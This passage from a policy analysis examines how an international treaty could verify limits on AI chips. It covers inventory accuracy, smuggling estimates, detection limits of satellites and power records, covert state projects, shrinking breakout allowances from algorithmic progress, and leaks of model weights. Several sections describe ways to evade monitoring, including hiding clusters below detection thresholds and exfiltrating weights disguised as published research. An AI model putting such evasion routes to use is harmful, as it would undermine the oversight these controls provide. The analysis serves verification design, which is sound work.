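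The parties agreed on the allowance and can add up the declarations, but they can only estimate the other two terms. Reporting an exact headroom, such as 58,000, would require the treaty body to know how many chips it had failed to find, so it should report a range. The bottom of the range matters most, because if it is below zero, the state may be able to break out within the warning time while appearing to comply.

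### Production and sales records

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the control of AI hardware into three problems: preventing misuse of chips at monitored sites, ensuring new chips go to those sites, and finding existing chips elsewhere. They expect new chips to be fairly easy to track. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors at a few factories could register every chip as it left. If inspectors then followed each chip to a monitored site, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began.

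Nobody kept such a register for the chips already sold. The fullest public reconstruction is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. It uses chipmakers' revenue to estimate how many chips of each kind were sold, then divides them among owners using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. Nvidia doesn't consistently break down its sales by chip, as Epoch AI notes, so the mix is partly guesswork. Nvidia's computing revenue was about $102 billion in its 2025 financial year. At roughly $30,000 per H100, a 1% error in that total corresponds to more than 30,000 chips.

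Sales records also include chips that are not yet in use. Chipmakers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not start running for months. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 but that only about 16 million were operating, assuming a delay of one quarter. The other 4 million, two and a half times the allowance in the example, were presumably in warehouses, in transit or in unfinished data centres, so an inventory that covered only working data centres would omit them.

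Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100e to a named company, but that its catalogue of large data centres locates only 15% of the total. A government could close much of this gap by requiring Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to disclose where their chips are, since these five companies together held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The 3.4 million H100e that belong to smaller companies and unknown owners outside China would be harder to locate. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave something like a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

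Comparing two records of a company's chips can reveal that some are unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia's own catalogue of Megaspeed's equipment listed about 86,000. Nobody has publicly established where the other 50,000 are, and Epoch AI allows that none of them may have gone to China.

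Small purchases are harder to find this way. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists buyers found in Chinese procurement records, including a state-owned institute that awarded a contract for four A100s, which the United States has barred from export to China since 2022. The supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Four chips do not matter for breakout, but thousands of such orders might, and few buyers publish a tender.

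### Declarations, inspections and location checks

Most existing chips would enter a treaty's inventory through their owners' declarations. Unlike satellite imagery, declarations can cover a university's single rack as easily as a giant data centre. They fail only when owners lie, so inspectors have to check them.

At a declared site, inspectors can compare serial numbers with the factory records and look for chips that are missing or came from elsewhere. Random sampling makes this manageable. If 1% of a state's inference racks had a forbidden connection, and inspectors could recognise one, a random check of 300 racks would find at least one 95% of the time. Random sampling doesn't work for hidden chips, because there is no list to sample from.

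Chips could also help verify their own location. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. This can show that a chip registered in Malaysia isn't in Beijing, but not which building it is in. The check is reliable only if nobody extracts the key, and many older chips weren't designed to support it.

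It also leaves inspectors to work out why some chips don't reply, because a chip may be either disconnected or broken. If 1% of a fleet of 10 million failed each year, that would be 100,000 chips, two-thirds the size of the hidden fleet in the example, and inspectors would need to see the broken chips to account for them.

### Satellites, power and people

Satellites reliably find only sites of about 10,000 H100e (10 megawatts) or more. That limit comes from a study, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, in which a classifier found every facility above it and missed all four smaller ones in the sample. A site of 10,000 H100e stands out because it has large cooling towers beside a fairly small building, but a site of 1,000 H100e can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a hotel. Aircraft would see more detail but need permission to fly over.

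Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre draws a steady load day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, of which 137 are known in the United States alone. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A hidden fleet of 150,000 H100e might be split across 15 sites above 10 megawatts or 150 much smaller ones. Satellites have a reasonable chance of finding the larger sites, but investigators looking for the smaller ones would have to check thousands of ordinary buildings.

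These limits apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Their figures come from public research, and intelligence agencies may do better. IFP recommends that American agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing without waiting for a treaty.

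Because each method has gaps, verification plans combine several. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, propose six layers:

| Layer | What it would do |
| --- | --- |
| Security features in the chip | Keep a trustworthy log of what the chip has done |
| Network taps | Copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work |
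| Analog sensors | Measure power and similar signals, and check that the declared work accounts for them |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations privately |
| Interviews | Question staff and look for inconsistencies |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence by human, cyber and signals intelligence |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as less robust supplements. They argue that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance without the others. For undeclared chips, this seems too hopeful about the first three layers, because a log or sensor covers only the machine it is attached to. Those three would help indirectly, by making it hard to take chips out of declared sites. Finding a site that was never declared would depend mostly on people. The personnel layers are at least almost ready, unlike the technical ones, but Baker and colleagues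 admit that nobody knows how well they would work against a state with loyal staff.

### How far current estimates disagree

The world total is the least disputed number, but it goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's count rose from 15 million H100e to 20 million by the end of 2025. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* calculates, from peak 8-bit speed, that the stock grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. At that rate, the total would be about 32 million in the middle of 2026 and about 50 million at the end of the year. The rate may hold for a while, since Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

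The larger figure in Li's title measures how many requests from AI agents the chips could serve at once. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) explains that this depends heavily on memory and on connections between chips, so one Nvidia GB300 equals eight H200s, a much bigger advantage than it has in peak speed. When Epoch AI checked the model against a real system, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted rate. Even so, a hidden fleet of new chips could be more useful for reinforcement learning than its H100e count suggests, because most of that work may be inference.

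Estimates for China vary more. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* puts the stock of Chinese companies at about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 two years earlier. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrives at 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, by adding up four sources:

| Source of computing | Median, H100e | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
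| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk article started from what Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk is still confident in the figure only to within a factor of ten. It asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

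Much of the disagreement is about which chips to include. If a treaty counted chips where they are located, the rented chips would count toward the allowances of Malaysia and other host countries. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total is 1.8 million. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips to the 1.16 million above also gives 1.8 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI, and both based part of their smuggling models on an earlier one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank.

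Smuggling alone could decide whether China was above or below the illustrative ceiling of 1.6 million H100e. By ChinaTalk's medians, its legal imports and its own production come to about 1.36 million, which leaves room for about 240,000 more. Published estimates of the smuggled stock fall on both sides of that:

| Estimate | What it covers | Median | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two Biden officials | Restricted Nvidia chips in China | about 25,000 chips | none given |
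| CNAS | Smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Smuggled through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The officials' figure comes from a Tom's Hardware article about Chinese plans for 39 data centres that would need more than 115,000 restricted chips. The article reports no direct proof that China has obtained these chips. The officials' figure is much lower than the other figures and hard to reconcile with the later criminal cases.

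Epoch AI estimated the smuggled total in two ways. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which describe diversions of almost 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. After discounting for false allegations and failed shipments, this method gave a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers inside China by their likely sales, and gave about 700,000. A single case can change such estimates considerably. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. That increase of 72,000 is larger than the 58,000 of headroom left in the example.

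Many owners of smuggled chips might declare them if a treaty promised not to penalise anyone for how they got them, since the buyers avoided American export controls but selling such chips is legal inside China. Even so, the estimates give reason to be cautious about inventories. Hundreds of thousands of chips probably left the recorded supply chain over two years while American agencies and several newspapers were looking, and the experts' ranges still span a factor of five or more.

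### What a covert project might hide

Plan A includes the most specific public estimate of how much a government could deliberately hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most chips are in huge data centres that use as much electricity as a power station can produce, and customer records from Nvidia and TSMC should lead to most of the others. A supplement to Plan A covers covert projects, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* summarises the reasoning.

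The median estimate is that a single Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI computing, with an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4%. This assumes that China starts a year before the deal, that both countries carry out their sides competently, and that the United States never gets unambiguous evidence of a violation. One co-author thinks an American project could probably hide about as much, but the team studied that case less closely.

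These percentages are judgements, and people on the team disagreed about them. The plan's figures in chips also vary. Half a percent of the scenario's 200 million H100e is 1 million, but one branch of the scenario gives the covert project about 500,000. A reader of the supplement quoted a median of 1.5 million, and one author explained that this was the figure before allowing for detection.

Another reader asked why the covert project in that branch needs more than ten years to do what the leading companies would have done in about one. An author answered that it has far fewer chips. If about half of the 200 million chips are doing AI research, the lawful effort is 200 times larger than one with 500,000. The breakout formula gives a much shorter time, about 19 months for 500,000 H100e to do 10^28 FLOP. The results differ because the formula is for a state that already knows what to train,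 whereas Plan A's covert project still has to do the research. Negotiators who used the ten-year figure would be assuming that this research stays slow.

The co-author who puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the deal at about 20% also thinks it possible that neither government will attempt a large one. Together, these views imply that an attempt would be quite likely to succeed. If the chance of an attempt were 40%, for example, a total risk of 20% would mean that an attempt had a 50% chance of success. A treaty that relied on governments not trying would need them to have strong reasons not to.

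### Why larger fleets are harder to verify

A breakout limit depends on the number of hidden chips, but the accuracy of an inventory is usually given as a percentage, and the same percentage error can hide more chips as the world's stock grows. A hidden fleet of 150,000 H100e is 0.5% of a world stock of 30 million but only 0.075% of 200 million. To rule it out, inspectors could lose track of at most one chip in 200 in the first case and about one in 1,300 in the second. If they still lost track of one in 200 in the second case, the hidden fleet could reach a million, more than three times the declared margin in the example. Even an error of 0.1%, the best that Plan A hopes for, would allow 200,000.

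Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at plants that handle material in bulk. The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is designed to separate about 8,000 kg a year, so at a plant that size a measurement error of only 0.1% is 8 kg. An error of 1% would be good for liquids flowing through miles of pipe, but it amounts to 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors at such plants therefore also use cameras, seals and checks on the pipework to show that nobody has removed anything.

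Chips should be easier to count than bulk nuclear material such as plutonium solution, because each chip is a single object with a serial number, like a sealed fuel rod. An inspector can open a rack and count its chips without error. Use weights are more like bulk material, because they depend on an estimate of a restricted inference fleet's training capacity, which inspectors can't check by counting. For both chips and nuclear material, the best protection is to track them from the start, so that inspectors don't have to infer a loss from totals that don't match.

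One advantage of growth is that a treaty that tracked production from its first day would soon have good records for most of the world's chips. After a year in which the stock grew 2.6-fold, more than 60% of all the chips ever sold were less than a year old. The number of chips hidden before the treaty began would not grow, but the allowance is fixed, so they would use up as much of it in the fifth year as in the first. New losses would add to them. If factories shipped 100 million H100e a year and inspectors lost track of 0.1% of them, another 100,000 would go missing every year.

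Dismantling most of the world's chips would make the counting easier, but a participant in the online debate about Plan A pointed out that it could also make a secret project more important. A secret project with 100,000 chips has little strategic value while lawful companies run hundreds of millions, but it might be the most powerful one left if the world had given up its AI chips.

### Headroom as a range

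The table applies Plan A's 80% range for hidden chips to the state in the example and assumes a world stock of 30 million H100e. The misreported shares are invented, and all three columns assume that the restrictions on correctly reported inference chips hold.

| | Favourable | Central | Unfavourable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declared margin | 307,000 | 307,000 | 307,000 |
| Hidden chips | 30,000 (0.1%) | 150,000 (0.5%) | 420,000 (1.4%) |
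| Loss from misreported inference chips | 49,500 (0.5%) | 99,000 (1%) | 198,000 (2%) |
| Headroom | about 228,000 | about 58,000 | about −311,000 |
| Breakout time | 210 days | 187 days | 151 days |

The declared figures alone gave a breakout time of 223 days. In the central case the state meets the 180-day requirement by a week. In the unfavourable case it misses by a month, though inspectors would see the same declaration in both cases. Both errors are unlikely to be at their worst together unless the state is cheating, which is what the treaty is meant to guard against.

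With a threshold of 10^28 FLOP, hidden chips matter mainly because they add to the declared fleet. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, 150,000 hidden H100e could break out on their own within weeks, as could chips at a closed military site, and no margin in the declared fleet would prevent it. The accuracy an inventory needs therefore depends on the breakout threshold, and a low threshold could require more accurate counting than any of these methods can deliver.

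To keep its headroom above zero even in the unfavourable case, the state would have to reduce its counted fleet from 1.3 million H100e to about 990,000. An honest state would have to make the same cut as a dishonest one, because the other parties can't tell them apart. The treaty could make the cut smaller by letting a state use a narrower range once it had opened its customs records, electricity data and chip purchases to inspectors. Governments that might otherwise resist inspection would then have a reason to accept it, since each improvement in the count would let them keep more chips.

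## How better algorithms and leaked models reduce the headroom

So far the example has kept the breakout threshold fixed at 10^28 FLOP. But the amount of computing needed to reach a dangerous capability depends on the developer's methods. If someone finds a way to reach the same capability with half the computing, a state that learns the method can break out with 5×10^27 FLOP, which takes half as long with the same chips.

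Researchers describe this in terms of effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) defines it this way:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from better software

Suppose that efficiency improves by a factor g each year. A threshold in FLOP then has to fall to keep its original meaning:

threshold after t years = original threshold ÷ g^t

The allowance is proportional to the threshold, so it falls at the same rate. If g is 3, an allowance of 1.6 million H100e becomes about 536,000 after one year and 179,000 after two.

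### How fast algorithms improve

Much policy writing still relies on a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compared 231 models released from 2012 to 2023. It found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months, which is roughly a threefold fall each year. MIRI's draft treaty uses the threefold figure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists a similar rate for image recognition, a halving every nine months. But Epoch AI's estimate covers only pre-training, and its data end before reasoning models appeared.

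Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put models' scores from many benchmarks on one scale and found that the compute leading models need for a given capability falls sixfold a year. The estimate ranged from no progress to 50-fold a year, depending on which model family the paper used to estimate the effect of compute.

Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once someone has shown that it is possible. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher measured how quickly the least compute used to reach it fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. One small Qwen model outperformed a predecessor from seven and a half months earlier that had used ten times the compute. But the results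 for individual levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and one commenter thought this showed that the method was unreliable. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

Catching up is probably faster than advancing the frontier, because later developers can copy methods and learn from a stronger model's output. A state trying to build something nobody has built gets less of this help. The frontier rate is therefore the better guide for a breakout threshold until someone has trained the dangerous system. After that, the catch-up rate applies to everyone else.

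Other research suggests that algorithmic progress might slow under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the past gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, and from later finding a better balance between a model's size and its training data. The gain depends heavily on the size of the run. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of progress might amount to only a 20-fold gain, or about 1.35-fold a year, whereas an earlier estimate implied 22,000-fold over the decade. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if computing power had not grown. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates progress at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed.

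This is less reassuring than it looks, because a breakout is a large run, where such methods help most. *On the Origin* reports that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3×10^16. If researchers found a similar method during a pause, inspectors would see a modest gain in the small runs that the treaty allowed, but a cheating state might get a much larger gain in a breakout. The state would be taking a risk, though, because many ideas that work in small runs fail in large ones.

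After reviewing most of this evidence, Epoch AI guesses that algorithmic progress is about tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute needed to reach a given capability varied by up to 61-fold from one developer to another, so a threshold based on typical methods could be far too high for a state that has the best ones.

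### What happens to the example state

The example state has 1.3 million H100e of declared load and 150,000 hidden chips, so 1.45 million already count against its allowance of about 1,607,000. Leaving misreported use aside, its headroom runs out when the falling allowance reaches that total:

years until the headroom is gone = ln(allowance ÷ chips counted) ÷ ln(g)

| Yearly improvement (g) | Headroom gone after | Allowance after one year | Hidden chips alone reach the allowance after |
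| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3-fold | 143 days | 1.24 million H100e | 9 years |
| 3-fold | 34 days | 536,000 | 2.2 years |
| 10-fold | 16 days | 161,000 | 1 year |
| 20-fold | 13 days | 80,000 | 9 or 10 months |

The 1.3-fold row is close to the rate for small runs in *On the Origin*, and is roughly what negotiators might hope for from a treaty that restricted research. Even at that rate, the state would have to start giving up chips within five months. If inspectors also counted the 99,000 H100e of misreported use from the central case, threefold progress would remove the headroom in 12 days.

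The last column matters most for the treaty's survival, because once the allowance has fallen to 150,000, the state could scrap every declared chip and still break out within 180 days using the chips at its hidden sites.

### What leaked and published models add

Better algorithms lower the threshold gradually, but a leaked model can lower it in a day. The size of the drop depends on what separates existing models from a dangerous one. If a state had to train a new model from scratch, stolen weights that had taken 10^26 FLOP to train would represent only 1% of the work in a 10^28 run. If only post-training were missing, as Larsen and colleagues think possible, the weights would supply nearly all of the work. If they saved 70% of it, the figure used earlier by analogy with enriched uranium, the allowance would drop at once to about 480,000 H100e. Algorithmic progress of threefold a year would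 take 13 months to cause the same loss.

Barnett classifies the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse. The weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte. Developers make many copies during ordinary training, and nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy is gone. If a thief shared the weights with only a few people, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but could hardly verify that they had succeeded.

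Some developers publish their models' weights deliberately. The essay that proposed an Iran-style pause put the best downloadable models six to eight months behind the leading closed ones in September 2026. If that gap persisted, within a year a state could download a model close to today's best closed ones, unless the treaty also stopped companies from publishing weights.

Distillation, training one model on the output of a stronger one, doesn't require the stronger model's weights. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation brings a model close to the capabilities of an existing one but doesn't by itself produce a stronger one. It is therefore a smaller problem under MIRI's draft, which keeps lawful models at their current capabilities, than under Plan A, where a covert project could keep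 learning from each new model that customers can use.

Post-training can improve a model suddenly. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were as large an improvement as the Transformer on at least some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that the early ones brought a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency. Another gain of that size would cut the example state's allowance to about 160,000 H100e, and a state that already had suitable weights could get this gain without repeating the pre-training. Companies publish little about how much compute they use for post-training, so outsiders can't reliably estimate the trend.

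A state can also let a model work longer on each problem. A breakout limit doesn't count this because it isn't training, but Barnett warns that it might make an existing model dangerous. The main safeguard would be that so much inference might need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching. Algorithms for running models are improving too, which weakens that safeguard. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that they improve about threefold a year, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition.

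### When AI does the research

All these rates come from years when AI companies were hiring fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites headcount growth of about 140% a year since ChatGPT's release in 2022. Research effort could grow much faster than that if AI systems did the research. There are early signs that AI is already helping. Epoch AI found that, among contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the share of working days on which people added code requiring very high effort rose from about 2% to about 8% in the year to mid-2026.

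Whether this leads to runaway progress depends on the returns to research, which researchers measure with a number r:

doubling all research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2^r

More efficient algorithms let a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips. If r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a bigger one and progress accelerates without new hardware, whereas progress fades if r is below 1. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI, and may be too high because they credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments, and millions of them might struggle to divide up the work and combine the results.

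Epoch AI's review concludes that these bottlenecks will probably prevent an explosion, but puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement within a year at about 15%. After such an improvement, an allowance of 1.6 million H100e would shrink to 16, the size of the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored.

Use weights make this danger easy to overlook. The example state's 10 million inference chips count for only 100,000 H100e because they are bad at training. But AI systems that do research run as inference, so those chips could run a very large number of them, and their discoveries would lower the threshold for everyone.

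### Openness and leakage in Plan A

Under Plan A, companies would keep developing new algorithms. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares three arrangements for who may see them. With total research transparency, almost all code and experiments become public immediately, while weights and some of the data stay in guarded data centres. With filtered transparency, researchers and auditors work inside a security boundary, and the public sees only redacted reports. With algorithmic security, the researchers and auditors also can't leave or communicate with the outside.

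| Arrangement | Algorithmic progress leaked | Progress in weights leaked | Total a covert project could use | Safety-relevant information the public gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The first column comes from the transparency plan and the rest from a Plan A author, who assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. A thief who steals the weights gets the half that comes from training compute. For total transparency, half of 67% plus half of 10% is about 38%. The author's table labels the first column as the share "defended", but the totals follow only if it means the share leaked, as the transparency plan labels it. The team calls its leakage figures very rough and would like security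 experts to make their own estimates.

To apply these shares roughly to the hidden chips, suppose that lawful algorithms improve threefold a year and that, with total transparency, a covert project gets 67% of the improvement, measured in multiplicative terms. Its own methods then improve by 3^0.67, or about 2.1-fold a year, and the 150,000 hidden chips would reach the shrinking allowance after about 3.2 years. With filtered transparency, the project's methods improve 1.7-fold a year and the chips would reach the allowance after about 4.6 years. With algorithmic security, the figures are 1.2-fold and about 15 years. Secrecy would be much less effective against an overt breakout, because a state that seized the data centres on its territory would get the algorithms and weights inside them.

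The AI Futures Project still recommends total transparency, because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. Outside experts could check companies' safety arguments, and anyone could search the records for violations. Companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms if competitors could copy them the same day. But leading companies and parts of the US government would probably resist, and a company might avoid safety research that could embarrass it.

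The protection for weights also looks weaker than the 10% figure suggests. The plan would limit traffic out of the research data centres to about a megabyte per second. At that rate, a thief could copy out a one-terabyte model in less than 12 days. The plan would require everything sent out to be published, so the thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary research results, but would have a great deal of published material to hide them in.

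Strict secrecy would be hard to achieve in any case. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), identifies 44 ways such knowledge can escape, including casual conversations and conference talks. The top two of its five security levels would involve measures such as shielded facilities, government vetting and limits on researchers' travel, which companies might not manage without government help. *Secret Sauce* offers somewhat more hope for ordinary commercial secrecy, since the lasting differences between developers suggest that methods spread more slowly than people often assume.

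The AI Futures Project considers secrecy very difficult, so it relies mainly on slowing the discovery of new algorithms. It would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks or software designed for particular hardware.

### Restricting research

MIRI's draft goes further and would try to stop general-purpose algorithmic progress altogether. The case for this is clearest over a long pause. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after about 13 years a single H100e could do in 180 days what takes 10^28 FLOP today. Reaching that point would take about six years with tenfold yearly progress and about 54 with 1.3-fold. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers, and consider this morally undesirable even if it were possible.

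Sudden advances are a separate worry because they give little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They also fear that a different approach to AI might need far less compute. One reader made a similar point in a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, assuming that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. If that contested figure is right, a person's first 20 years take about 6×10^23 operations, below MIRI's run limit of 10^24 FLOP.

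Inspectors would enforce the ban by restricting monitored runs to an approved list of algorithms that predate the agreement. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of illegal research. MIRI acknowledges that large secret clusters would remain a problem, since nobody there would follow the list. Inspectors would also interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, so a government could not easily recruit the best of them into a secret project unnoticed.

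Barnett thinks some restrictions would be necessary for any pause longer than a few months, but raises several objections. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A government might bar inspectors from its classified programmes, and a government that had no such programmes would have trouble proving it. Rules for human researchers would also be far less effective once AI systems could do the work. This last objection seems the most serious, and is a strong argument for starting restrictions before AI research is fully automated.

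The ban would have to cover data as well as algorithms, because Epoch AI thinks better training data may account for most of the measured progress. It would also burden lawful users, since many of the methods that make a dangerous system cheaper to train would make a useful medical model cheaper too. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that a government could abuse its power to track researchers. They hope the ban would have little effect outside AI but expect it to be fairly broad within the field.

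### Lowering the allowance

Some progress would probably continue despite a ban, so the parties would need a way to lower the allowance. One option is an automatic cut every year. States would approve the whole schedule at the start, before any of them had to give up chips under it. But the schedule could easily be wrong. If the treaty cut the allowance threefold a year while methods improved tenfold, the breakout time of a state at its limit would fall from 180 days to 54 after one year and 16 after two. If methods improved only 1.3-fold a year, three years of threefold cuts would limit the state to 60,000 H100e when 730,000 would have been safe.

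The parties could correct the schedule as they measured progress, but published estimates of g range from under 2 to 60, and none includes what secret laboratories have learned. They could instead set the first allowance low enough that it would not need cutting for several years. To last five years at threefold annual progress, it would have to start at about 6,600 H100e, 1/243 of the allowance in the example. At 1.3-fold annual progress, it could start at about 430,000 H100e.

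Another option is to respond to particular leaks. In a simplified example from the essay that applied the Iran deal's method to AI, the most powerful permitted model is 20% better than the one before it, and someone then leaks a method that makes algorithms 20% more efficient. The treaty's governing body would consider ordering the best model's weights destroyed and returning everyone to the previous model. Customers of the destroyed model would lose a service they relied on, and other governments couldn't be sure that every copy was gone.

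Cutting chips would be easier to verify. In the running example, a 20% gain in efficiency would lower the allowance to about 1.34 million H100e, putting the state 110,000 over its limit. The rule would also let states harm each other in a new way, because a government whose fleet was far below the cap could publish an algorithm that was 20% more efficient and force a rival at the cap to scrap a sixth of its chips.

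The treaty would therefore need to specify who measures an improvement, how soon governments must remove chips and what happens if a government disputes the figure. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for lacking decision procedures, although the plan describes in detail how governments would make all computing visible to each other. The deadline is especially important because, with threefold annual progress, a state that spent six months disputing a cut would then need to remove more than 40% of its allowed chips to restore the original breakout time.
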